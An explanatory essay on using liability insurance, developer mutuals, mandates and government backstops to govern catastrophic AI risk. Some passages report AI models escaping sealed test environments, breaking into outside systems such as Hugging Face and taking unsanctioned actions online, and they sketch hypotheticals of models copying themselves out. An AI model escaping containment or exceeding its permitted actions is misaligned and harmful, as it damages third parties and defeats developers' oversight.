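# Insurance and industry mutuals for catastrophic AI risk: what governments can encourage, require or guarantee

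## How insurance can govern a dangerous industry, and what governments can do about it

Liability insurance pays the damages that a customer owes to other people. Motorists, surgeons, airlines and nuclear plant operators all carry it. Several proposals would extend it to the worst harms that artificial intelligence could cause, both to compensate victims and to make such harms less likely. The proposals apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has reason to ask how a developer tests its models, charge careless developers more and turn away the worst applicants. But developers may not buy this insurance, and insurers may not sell it, unless a government permits, requires or financially backs it.

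### The contract

Insurers also call liability insurance third-party cover because the person harmed is the third party, after the policyholder and the insurer. Fire insurance on one's own house is first-party cover because it pays for the policyholder's own loss. In return for a premium, usually yearly, the insurer promises to pay damages up to a policy limit. The policyholder pays the first part of the loss, up to a fixed amount called the deductible. Exclusions list the kinds of loss the policy doesn't cover, such as losses from acts of war.

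Suppose a court orders a developer to pay $500 million, and the developer's policy has a $10 million deductible and a $200 million limit. The developer pays the first $10 million, the insurer pays the next $200 million, and the developer still owes the remaining $290 million. If the policy excludes the loss, the developer owes the full $500 million.

A limit can apply to each claim or to everything the insurer pays in a policy period. The overall ceiling is the "aggregate" in NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms*, a reference list from the association of US insurance regulators. The per-claim kind matters most where one mistake harms many people. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the case of a technology company with a $5 million per-claim limit and a single data breach that leads to fifty lawsuits. Its insurer pays $5 million in total, because there was only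 one underlying error. A flaw in a widely used AI model could have the same shape. (Cristian Trout, on whose work much of this debate draws, is a research fellow at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up in the business of AI cover. He states that the company did not fund the article.)

Insurers can make these promises because most accidents are independent of one another. Nobody knows which of a hundred thousand drivers will crash this year, but the number of crashes is fairly predictable, so insurers can collect enough in premiums to pay for them. Premiums can't be relied on to cover correlated losses, which strike many policyholders at once from one cause. Insurers protect themselves against these by buying reinsurance, which is insurance from other insurers. Reinsurance can spread the losses from a Florida hurricane over capital from several continents, but it helps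 only if the same event does not also hit the reinsurer's other customers.

### How an insurer changes conduct

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that private insurers can sometimes regulate conduct better than government does. One starting point is that an insurer that has already collected the premium saves money whenever an accident is avoided. In a condensed version for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, they add that competition gives insurers another motive. An insurer that knows of a cheap precaution can require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals.

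The most basic tool is the premium. When an insurer charges less to customers who take a precaution, each customer can weigh the discount against the cost of the precaution. The premium then works like a privately run Pigouvian tax, a charge set to match the harm that an activity does to others. A safety agency usually has to impose a measure on every firm or on none, whereas a discount leads firms to adopt the measure if they can do so cheaply and leaves the rest to pay for their extra risk.

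To set such a price, the insurer has to find out what the customer is doing. Underwriters, the staff who decide whom to insure and at what price, begin with long questionnaires and then check the answers. Ben-Shahar and Logue describe pollution insurers that send engineers to see how a landfill is built and how the operator disposes of waste. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers the liability of US nuclear operators, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums by an "engineering rating factor", as Trout reports. For AI, Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, proposes red-teaming as the equivalent of the plant inspection. Testers attack a live system to find out what it can be made to do, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a reactor.

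An insurer can attach conditions to a policy even if it cannot tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk. Cyber insurers require customers to use multi-factor authentication, and they did not need a precise model of hacking to see that it helps. An insurer can also refuse cover, but this puts pressure only on customers who cannot operate without insurance because the law, a lender or a business partner requires it. A frontier developer under no such requirement can carry on uninsured. After an accident, the insurer can decline to pay if the policyholder lied on the application or broke the policy's terms, for example through gross negligence. In liability insurance this is a crude sanction, because it may also leave the victims uncompensated.

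Insurers can also act on a whole industry at once. American insurers funded Underwriters' Laboratories to study the fire hazards of electricity and certify products, and in 1959 they set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars protect people in a crash. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, who all have ties to the same start-up, present these organisations as models for AI in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Car insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags. Ben-Shahar and Logue explain why an insurer might pay for precautions that its customers would not. A hidden tracking device in a car also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, so each owner has too little reason to buy one. An insurer that covers many cars gets more of the benefit, and insurers have offered discounts of around 20% to owners who install one.

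Baker and Swedloff (2012), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, count seven categories of such tools. An insurer must know enough, and have enough money at stake, to find any of them worth using.

### Moral hazard and the net regulatory effect

Insurance also gives policyholders less reason to prevent losses, because they no longer bear the full cost. Economists call the resulting drop in care moral hazard. It grows with the amount of cover, because a policy that pays for everything leaves the policyholder with less at stake than one with a low limit and a large deductible. Much of insurers' supervision of their customers is meant to limit moral hazard.

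Showing that insurers inspect, advise and set conditions is therefore not enough to show that insurance reduces harm, because the cover itself can increase harm through moral hazard. Trout uses the term net regulatory effect for the amount by which the insurer's demands and services reduce harm, minus the amount by which the cover increases it. To use invented numbers again, suppose an uninsured developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing a disaster. It buys insurance and takes less care, and the chance rises to 1.3%. The insurer's inspections then bring it down to 1.1%, which still leaves the public worse off than if nobody had sold the policy. The insurance has a net regulatory effect only if the inspections bring the chance below 1%.

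Trout writes that there is agreement that insurers sometimes achieve this. The dispute is over how often, how strongly and under what conditions. It is hard to settle because nobody can observe how the same firms would have behaved without insurance. Liability cover adds a further difficulty. The insurer loses money when a court or a settlement makes its customer pay, so good lawyers and thin records can reduce its losses without reducing the harm to people.

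Trout's framework has two steps. The first is to check whether something was already distorting the firm's incentives before it was insured. If a firm already takes every precaution that prevents more harm than it costs, an insurer has nothing to improve, and moral hazard can only make the firm less careful. The second step is to check whether the insurer has the means and the motive to correct the distortion. He finds several distortions among frontier developers. They are racing for a market that investors expect to be enormous. A developer that pays for safety research shares much of the benefit with its competitors. One company's disaster would damage the reputation of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 did for American nuclear operators. Founders of technology start-ups also tend to be overconfident. Each distortion gives an insurer something to correct, but the first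 step does not establish that an insurer would correct it.

### A firm that cannot pay

The textbook distortion arises when a party cannot pay in full the damages for which a court has found it liable. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, called such a party judgment-proof. It does not fully compensate its victims, and it has too little reason to be careful beforehand because it can lose no more than it has.

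Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and each year runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year. A precaution that costs $2 billion a year and halves the risk would be worthwhile for society, because it would prevent $2.5 billion of expected harm a year. But it would save the developer only $500 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs.

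The table shows what insurance does to that decision, on the simplifying assumption that the premium equals the insurer's expected payments and nothing more.

| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Developer's expected yearly cost without the precaution | With the precaution, not counting its $2 billion price | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $1.0 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
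| $500 billion of cover, premium follows the precautions taken | $5.0 billion | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| $500 billion of cover, insurer cannot see the precautions | $5.0 billion | $5.0 billion | nothing |
| $20 billion of cover, premium follows the precautions taken | $1.2 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

The developer buys the precaution only in the second row. The third row is worse than having no insurance, because the policy covers everything the developer stood to lose and the premium is no lower if it takes care. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) likewise finds that a duty to insure tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken the incentive to take care when they cannot.

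The $20 billion in the last row is roughly the most that Trout thinks any one company can assemble from commercial insurers. Cover of that size hardly changes the sum. This developer also wouldn't buy it voluntarily, because a $500 billion disaster would bankrupt it with or without the policy, and the insurer's money would go to the victims. This is the classic reason for an insurance mandate, a legal duty to carry cover of a stated kind and size.

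Moral hazard also depends on which part of a loss the policy covers. If the policy pays the first $20 billion, a developer facing a $15 billion claim loses only its deductible, so moral hazard is strong for accidents of that size. According to Trout, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil prefers a policy that starts to pay only after the developer's own assets have run out, which keeps all of those assets at risk.

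Whether frontier developers are judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout asked which of them could survive an unexpected $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plainly could, with net assets that he put in the hundreds of billions each, but several start-ups plausibly could not. He concluded, to his own surprise, that this problem is a weaker reason for insurance than racing, shared reputation and overconfidence. That is fair for a $20 billion loss, but he based the figure on what insurers can sell, and a catastrophe could cost more. Far fewer companies look able to survive a $500 billion liability.

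### Catastrophic losses and ordinary ones

A catastrophic AI loss here means very large harm to third parties that an AI model causes or that someone uses one to cause. The standard examples are a biological attack planned with a model's help, the failure of a power grid or other critical infrastructure, and a system that escapes its developer's control. Trout sets the minimum at $100 million for a single, sudden and rare event, but many of the scenarios under discussion are far larger. He puts the global cost of the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack at roughly $10 billion and that of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at roughly $16 trillion.

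Most legal claims over AI are small and recurrent by comparison. A chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person, who sues for defamation, or a publisher finds its text in a model's output and sues for breach of copyright. Such claims can be expensive, but insurers learn from each one how often they arise and how much they cost. Developers learn too, because the bills arrive within a few years of the conduct that led to them. If the injured party is a customer, the developer also stands to lose business. Existing policies probably cover many of these claims already, but they commonly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

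Pooling works badly for catastrophic risks because there is little or no record of losses to price from, the people harmed may never have dealt with the developer, and one event could exhaust every policy it touches. Trout accepts this but argues that insurers are valuable more for their scrutiny of the risk than for their capital. An insurer with a great deal of money exposed to a rare disaster cannot wait for claims and then adjust its prices, so it has to study the danger beforehand and supervise the policyholder.

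Insurance does not fit two kinds of harm well: misuse and human extinction. A terrorist cannot insure against liability for his own attack, so insurance for misuse would cover the developer's liability for failing to prevent it. Insurers have found losses that involve criminals especially hard to reduce. No contract can compensate anyone for human extinction, but precautions against insurable disasters may also make extinction less likely.

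### Who owns the insurer

How an insurer treats a careless customer depends a good deal on whose money it would lose. Most familiar insurance companies are stock insurers, meaning that outside shareholders own them and take the profit, and policyholders are only customers.

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders, who elect its board and receive its surpluses. A developer in an AI mutual would therefore gain when its competitors had fewer accidents. Members also understand one another's technology better than outsiders do. Trout reports broad scholarly agreement that mutuals tend to have less moral hazard and do more to prevent losses. The American nuclear industry has a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, alongside American Nuclear Insurers. The obvious worry is that AI developers would elect the board of the insurer that supervises them.

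A pure captive, an insurer that one company owns and that insures only that company, goes further in that direction. Large corporations use captives for legitimate reasons, such as lower overheads and direct access to reinsurance. But a captive provides almost no check on a developer, because any loss that isn't reinsured stays within the same corporate group and the parent can overrule any inspector. Trout expects the largest technology companies to use captives to satisfy a loosely drafted insurance mandate.

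When ordinary insurers won't cover a risk, regulators can approve or impose a joint underwriting association, a pool in which each insurer covers a share so that no single company has to risk its survival. Trout thinks such a pool would charge AI developers more than a mutual would and have a more adversarial relationship with them, which some critics of self-regulation might see as an advantage.

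### What governments can do

Governments need to settle liability before insurance policy, because nobody needs cover for damages that no court will award. Under an ordinary negligence rule, the victim must prove that the developer was careless. Strict liability removes that requirement. Exclusive liability places all responsibility for an accident on one party, such as the developer, so that victims and insurers know in advance who will pay. Trout favours clear, strict rules because they leave insurers fewer ways to save money through litigation. Under any liability rule, a government can be heavily involved in the insurance or barely involved.

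At a minimum, governments can allow insurers to pool data and competing developers to agree on safety conditions, both of which may conflict with antitrust law. According to an article from the Cato Institute, a Supreme Court ruling that federal antitrust law applied to insurance sold across state lines threatened the bureaus through which insurers set rates together, and Congress then passed the McCarran-Ferguson Act in 1945. Trout believes the Act would already protect an AI mutual from much of federal antitrust law. It does not protect boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

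With little more effort, a government can endorse a mutual by announcing that it welcomes the mutual and does not intend to challenge it. That may be enough for company lawyers who fear prosecution. A government can also bring developers, insurers and its own agencies together to share incident reports and work through disaster scenarios, as the federal terrorism insurance programme already obliges insurers to do. Trout rates these exercises highly, because insurers have coped much better with dangers they had thought about in advance than with those that surprised them.

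Requiring cover is a larger step, and what a mandate achieves depends mostly on how it is drafted. The legislator must decide which companies it binds, which losses the policy must include, how high the limit must be, and whether a captive insurer is acceptable. A mandate also doesn't ensure that anyone will sell the required cover. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects that few or none would voluntarily offer a frontier developer much more than $500 million of catastrophic cover. A government that requires more must therefore find someone to provide it, through a mutual or by compelling insurers to join a joint underwriting association. Otherwise the mandate will in effect ban the activity.

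Finally, a government can offer a guarantee, or public backstop. It promises to pay or share losses above a set level, so that private insurers know the most they can lose. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost American insurers $32.5 billion, and the insurers then restricted terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Construction projects that needed the cover for their loans stalled, and the federal government stepped in with subsidised support. Even without a statute, a developer may expect rescue if officials consider it vital to the economy or to national security, and so take less care, which economists call charity hazard. Unlike this implicit guarantee, an explicit one lets the government set terms and charge for it. Governments can easily combine these measures, and most serious proposals use more than one.

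There are five main views on how far governments should go. The first is that they should leave the matter to the insurance market, and the second is that they should require developers to carry insurance and steer them into a mutual. The third adds a public guarantee to these measures. The fourth is that the largest losses should fall on other developers, on investors or on a fund financed by a government fee. The fifth is that governments should not rely on insurers at all. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can price a catastrophe that has not happened, whether insurance prevents harm or merely reduces claims, and whether an insurer owned by AI developers can be trusted to supervise them.

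## The case for letting the insurance market develop by itself

A government could settle who is liable for AI accidents and leave the rest to insurers. Liability insurance has adapted to new kinds of lawsuit before, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), two American specialists in insurance law, expect it to do so again. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted". Their advice is for courts rather than legislators, but it supplies most of the premises needed to argue for leaving insurance to the market.

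Companies' existing insurance may already cover some harm caused by AI. A general liability policy that covers bodily injury usually does not distinguish between injuries caused by a person and those caused by a program. Insurers call this silent cover, because the policy neither includes nor excludes AI by name. Affirmative cover expressly names the AI losses it insures. Abraham and Sharkey find only "tiny bits" of affirmative cover so far, but they point out that cyber insurance also began that way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States.

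They also want courts to consider different kinds of AI harm separately. A robot that injures a worker and a chatbot that defames a stranger raise different insurance problems, and difficulty insuring one harm need not make the other hard to insure. A court ruling on an injury can ask whether insurers cover that kind of injury, instead of whether "AI" is insurable. Geistfeld (2026) is more concerned, warning in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability for enterprises could raise the cost of insurance so much that it harms the people it should protect.

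A defender of the market can also argue that excluding AI from general policies could improve safety. An insurer that covers AI silently, under a policy that neither mentions nor excludes it, has not priced the risk and has little reason to inspect it. Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers in the London market, surveyed 144 participants in 2025 and found that they collected little data on how customers used AI. Silent cover therefore creates moral hazard with almost no supervision to offset it. If insurers exclude AI from general policies and then sell separate cover for it, they will have to ask customers about it. On this view, the exclusions that alarm many businesses are an early stage in the market's development.

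### What existing policies pay for

So far the claims have been manageable. IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) describes a report in which Allianz Commercial, a large corporate insurer, says it is already tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros. They include accidents that claimants blame on defective AI safety systems in vehicles, and lawsuits by shareholders who say executives misled them about AI. Allianz thinks such cases could easily cost the whole industry around $100 million, which would not put AI among the top twenty causes of loss for commercial insurers. John Doyle, who runs Marsh, the largest insurance broker, spoke in October 2026 of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, 2026).

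Allianz itself warns against taking much comfort from this, because insurers may record an AI loss as an ordinary cyber or product claim. Silent cover also doesn't extend to everything. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and finds that insurers expressly cover some losses, exclude others and leave the rest to policies that do not mention AI. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2026) goes further and argues that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave organisations exposed to significant harms. Kenneally has a commercial interest in this gap, because she runs a company that aims to sell underwriters the evidence to price AI, but the gap may still be real.

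The main difficulty with silent cover is that nobody knows what it is worth until a court decides. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than twenty of Meta's insurers had no duty to pay for its defence against thousands of claims over social media addiction, even though the claimants had pleaded negligent design. An AI developer could likewise discover that its insurers do not have to pay, but after a much larger loss.

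Events in the summer of 2026 made that prospect easier to imagine and gave companies a reason to want explicit cover. In July Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, disclosed that an intruder had broken into its systems, and five days later OpenAI acknowledged that the intruder was its own AI. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking skills in a sealed environment with their safeguards switched off. The models found an unknown flaw in the software containing them, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face while trying to solve the test. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. The UK AI Security Institute then reported that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic reported that its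 models had entered other organisations' systems. None of these incidents did substantial harm.

*When AI Goes Rogue* (2026), by the law firm Stewarts, considers how ordinary policies might respond to such an attack. It finds the victim in a fairly good position, because a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whether the intruder is a person or a program, and few insurers have adopted AI exclusions that would change this. The company whose agent escaped is worse off. Its cyber policy may not cover an attack on someone else, and its professional liability policy generally requires a wrongful act by the company, which is hard to identify when the software acted by itself. This gives Abraham and Sharkey some support on the victim's own insurance, but cover for a frontier developer's liability to the victim is more doubtful.

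### The exclusions

Insurers have meanwhile been preparing to exclude AI from general policies. The Insurance Services Office, part of the data company Verisk, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In January 2026, it made three optional exclusions for generative AI available. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of them. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (a category that includes defamation) arising from generative AI. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 excludes bodily injury and property damage from the part of a policy that covers a company's products and finished work.

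Insurers seem to have written these forms with chatbots in mind, but the forms would also apply to catastrophes. If a terrorist killed people with a weapon that a language model helped him design, the victims' injuries would arguably arise from generative AI. An insurer that had attached the broadest form to its policy could refuse to pay.

The most detailed account of the exclusions is *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. It reports that more than sixty insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions. Some have written their own. W.R. Berkley's version bars any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover if the claimant's lawyer merely mentions AI in the complaint.

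Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* reports that insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions across 49 states by the middle of 2026. That is about 48 a state, so the total probably reflects the same few forms filed repeatedly by the same few dozen groups. Insurers also do not necessarily use the forms they file. AIG says that it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically and has no current plan to apply the exclusion, and the Bloomberg Law article describes the rollout to date as limited. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) relays Kenneally's claim that many companies have already lost cover without knowing it. The filings show that insurers want the option to exclude generative AI, but they do not show how many customers have lost cover.

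Customers are also pushing back. In October Nick Studer, who heads Marsh's brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step". He said Marsh would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed such exclusions, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, which carries Wall Street Journal reporting. Studer argues that AI mostly adds to familiar risks and can't be separated from them. If a company's software and an employee's mistake both contributed to an accident, an exclusion can lead to a long dispute over which caused it. Marsh acts for the buyers, so its objection is to be expected. Still, the threat to move business elsewhere is the kind of discipline that defenders of the market have in mind, and it doesn't require legislation.

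Leaving the market to develop by itself may work less well for new risks. Studer accepts in a letter that brokers, insurers and clients must work together on "genuinely novel exposures" from AI agents and autonomous decisions. Verisk is considering another set of exclusions for AI agents.

### Approval is a decision too

American insurers file this kind of policy wording with state insurance commissioners, who can approve or refuse it. CSIS cites an April 2026 report in The Information, a technology publication, that commissioners had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI. Practice varies widely by state.

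So a government that "leaves it to the market" still decides who bears AI losses, because its insurance commissioner must either approve or refuse exclusions. If the commissioner refuses an exclusion, the general policy continues to cover AI losses, and the insurer must absorb them, charge every customer more or stop selling the policy in that state. If the commissioner approves it, the losses fall on the policyholder, or on the victim if the policyholder can't pay.

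Refusing to approve AI exclusions, however, would force insurers to keep a risk they have not priced. That would preserve silent cover, with all its uncertainty, and give insurers no better means of supervising anyone. It could also delay the separate market that Abraham and Sharkey expect. Commissioners can instead choose which wording to approve. An exclusion for losses caused by AI is easier to defend than one for any lawsuit that mentions AI, and a commissioner could approve a broad exclusion only if the insurer offered to sell the missing cover separately. Defenders of the market have no obvious reason to oppose either approach, since both make it clearer what customers are buying.

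The exclusions matter most to ordinary businesses that use AI, because developers' contracts leave those businesses with much of the risk. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its liability to a customer to what that customer paid in the previous twelve months. Developers still need their own cover, because such terms do not stop third parties from suing them, and most victims of a catastrophe would be third parties.

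### What a developer can buy

Affirmative cover is growing. CFC, a specialist insurer, added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026. Cowbell, a cyber insurer, has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American businesses that use AI agents, on sale from January 2027. The policy will cover claims that arise when an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, including some claims for bodily injury, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*.

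Several of these products also involve the scrutiny that makes insurance interesting as a form of governance. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has sold a policy called aiSure since 2018. It pays if a particular AI system exceeds an error rate agreed with the customer, so Munich Re has to evaluate the system first. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, Trout's employer, requires customers to be certified against a safety standard for AI agents, with quarterly tests by outside evaluators.

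These methods suit a known system doing a known job much better than a new frontier model that millions of people will use for their own purposes. The Bloomberg Law article points out that some affirmative policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Others exclude systems whose workings the customer cannot explain. Frontier developers cannot fully explain their models, so such an exclusion could leave them with very little cover.

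Cover limits are also small. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an estimate by 37 authors from insurers, AI developers and research bodies that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage. The table compares this figure with current cover.

| Item | Amount | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of an Armilla policy for AI errors | up to $25 million | CSIS |
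| Limit of Munich Re's policy for model errors | up to $50 million | Hindustan Times |
| Limit at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | up to $50 million | CSIS |
| OpenAI's cover for emerging AI risks | up to $300 million | CSIS |
| Anthropic's settlement of a copyright case | $1.5 billion | CSIS |
| Direct damage from an AI catastrophe, estimated | about $100 billion | PYMNTS |

The figure for OpenAI comes from unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times in 2025, and the company may have bought more coverage since. But it is consistent with the ceiling of about $500 million that Trout expects. A single copyright settlement, which was not a catastrophe, cost Anthropic five times OpenAI's reported limit. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* says both companies considered paying large claims with money raised from investors.

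The largest AI companies seem to have the money for catastrophic cover, but insurers may be unable to supply it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that these companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He has reason to advertise a shortage, but Anthropic said something similar in the registration statement for its public share offering, released in October 2026. It warned investors that covering a catastrophic incident may be beyond the capacity or expertise of any single insurer "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic also said that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities "on commercially reasonable terms, or at all", in a passage quoted by National Law Review.

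Companies selling shares routinely list everything that might go wrong, so this warning reflects legal caution and doesn't show how much insurers could bear. Even so, a developer with strong reasons to reassure investors chose not to tell them that insurance would cover its worst case.

The same document bears on whether such a developer is judgment-proof. The blogger thezvi calculates from it, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand and has committed roughly $800 billion to computing power. Anthropic could probably survive the $20 billion liability that Trout thought might ruin several start-ups, so it has much more to lose from an accident of that size and less need of an insurer to pay for it. A loss several times larger could still exceed what it has, especially given its computing commitments.

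### The White House accord and directors' cover

A market can also support rules that companies make for themselves. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control: companies should monitor what their models can do, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, have an outside auditor repeat the check, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

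David Sacks, a venture capitalist on a new White House task force on AI, suggested in a social media post that insurers could give the accord some force. Companies buy directors-and-officers insurance to protect executives who are sued over their decisions. Sacks argued that if staff had reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances use the report to deny that cover.

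Suppose a developer's internal team reports that a model can escape its test environment, and the executives release it anyway. The model attacks several companies, the developer's shares fall and shareholders sue the executives. Their insurer finds the report, concludes that they hid a known problem when they renewed the policy, and refuses to pay. An executive who foresaw this would have a personal reason to deal with the report, however rich the company was. This is an advantage of insurance, because fines and damages usually fall on the company rather than on the executives who made the decision.

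However, the insurer would need grounds in the contract to withdraw cover. It could already refuse to pay if executives had lied in their application, so the accord would mainly supply better evidence. The accord would create a new duty only if insurers wrote its controls into their policies. Some insurers have instead introduced "absolute" AI exclusions in certain directors' policies. These exclude every AI claim, so the insurer has no AI cover to withdraw when an executive ignores a warning.

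The threat could also discourage the reports on which the accord depends. If executives can lose their insurance because of a written warning, they have a reason to prefer that nobody writes one. A wealthy company may be able to pay its executives' legal costs itself, which weakens the threat further. And directors' insurance mostly covers lawsuits by shareholders and regulators, so withdrawing it would not help the people the model had harmed.

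A more promising version would apply before an accident. Insurers could ask for the outside auditor's findings when a policy came up for renewal and offer better terms to companies that had fixed the problems, which would reward candour instead of punishing it. But under the accord the auditor reports to the board's committee, so insurers would have to demand the findings and be ready to turn away a developer that withheld them. Few will do that to a large customer if a rival will insure it without asking for the findings.

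### A working group on exclusions

CSIS shares much of Abraham and Sharkey's confidence in insurance, but it does not think the market should be left to form at its own pace. Cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature, and businesses are adopting AI much faster. Most of its proposals concern information rather than compulsion. (The nonprofit Fathom funded the work. One of the other proposals, for licensed private bodies to verify AI systems, is Fathom's own idea.)

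For the exclusions, CSIS wants the National Association of Insurance Commissioners to convene state regulators, with advice from the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the federal centre for AI standards. This would need no new law. The group would first recommend how broad an exclusion should be, so that fifty commissioners would not each have to judge the same wording. It might, for example, advise them to preserve cover for bodily injury or employment discrimination. It would also compile the approved filings into a national map of what businesses can no longer insure, because each commissioner now sees only the filings in one state.

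Finally, the group would set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI, excludes it or does not mention it. In 2019, Lloyd's of London similarly told its insurers to state whether each policy covered cyber losses. CSIS accepts that a deadline would produce some new exclusions, but expects customers who see a gap to ask for cover and insurers to start selling it.

For routine losses this plan is sensible and cheap. It also fits the market view, because buyers cannot shop for cover if they don't know what they have. But insurers that must declare a position on catastrophic losses will probably exclude them, because that is the easiest answer when losses have no clear upper bound and no history from which to price them. The declared positions would then show the gap in cover accurately without giving anyone a reason to fill it. CSIS appears to recognise this, since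 it separately proposes a federal backstop for such losses.

### Routine cover and catastrophic cover

Abraham and Sharkey could be right about nearly every AI lawsuit, and the largest losses could still be uninsured. The Bloomberg Law article reasonably argues that most AI accidents will be severe but not catastrophic, and that insurance may be largely irrelevant to harm on a civilisational scale. A loss of $20 billion or $100 billion would fall between those extremes. The legal system would survive it, and victims would expect someone to pay.

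Growth in routine cover brings in premiums, but it may do little to help with a loss of that size and could make insurers more reluctant to cover one. Suppose an insurer sells $25 million policies to 1,000 businesses that all use the same model. One flaw in the model could cost the insurer as much as $25 billion. If the model's developer then asks for a policy of its own, selling it would add to the insurer's exposure to the same event. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that turns into "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

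But the cyber insurance market grew large while leaving out some of the worst losses, and an AI market could do the same. Stewarts notes that insurers now widely exclude state-sponsored cyber attacks, following guidance from Lloyd's in 2022 and 2024.

Defenders of the market can reply that investors will fund more cover if it is profitable. Studer says there is too little capacity for AI risks today but that this is changing, and if developers will pay for billions of dollars of cover, someone may learn to supply it. But The Wall Street Journal reports that developers use specialist policies partly to reassure regulators and investors, since even a modest policy shows that an outsider has examined the risk and accepted some of it. A developer can get that benefit from a policy that covers far less than the harm the developer might cause, and it has little reason to buy more unless a law or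 a business partner requires it.

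## The case for requiring cover and steering developers into a mutual

The market has so far left the largest AI losses uninsured, and a government could respond by making the cover compulsory. The fullest plan for this, which Trout published in December 2025, would require a handful of frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against named catastrophes and bar them from buying it from their own subsidiaries. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell that much. Trout sees the shortage as an opportunity, because developers would then have to set up an insurer together, and it would have a reason to watch all of them.

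### Why developers take too little care

Developers have a commercial reason to fix faults that annoy their customers. Trout gives the example of hallucination, the tendency of chatbots to state invented facts. A company that fixed it would win a lot of business. Developers get no such commercial signal about a rare catastrophe that harms strangers until it happens. In one of Trout's hypothetical cases, a model copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone stops it. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was a milder version of this.

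Competition for market share makes the neglect worse. In 2025 investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, so they evidently expected an enormous market. A start-up that is losing money can fail by falling behind, and its managers worry about that more than about being sued for an accident that may never happen.

As evidence, Trout cites press reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities, or ran them only after releasing the model. He also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have "more" or "much more" priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, the combined share held steady but fewer people chose "much more". He infers that researchers are most worried about the neglect of catastrophes. This evidence is thin, because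 the press reports cover only a few cases and the survey measures what researchers would like, not whether the extra work would be worth its cost.

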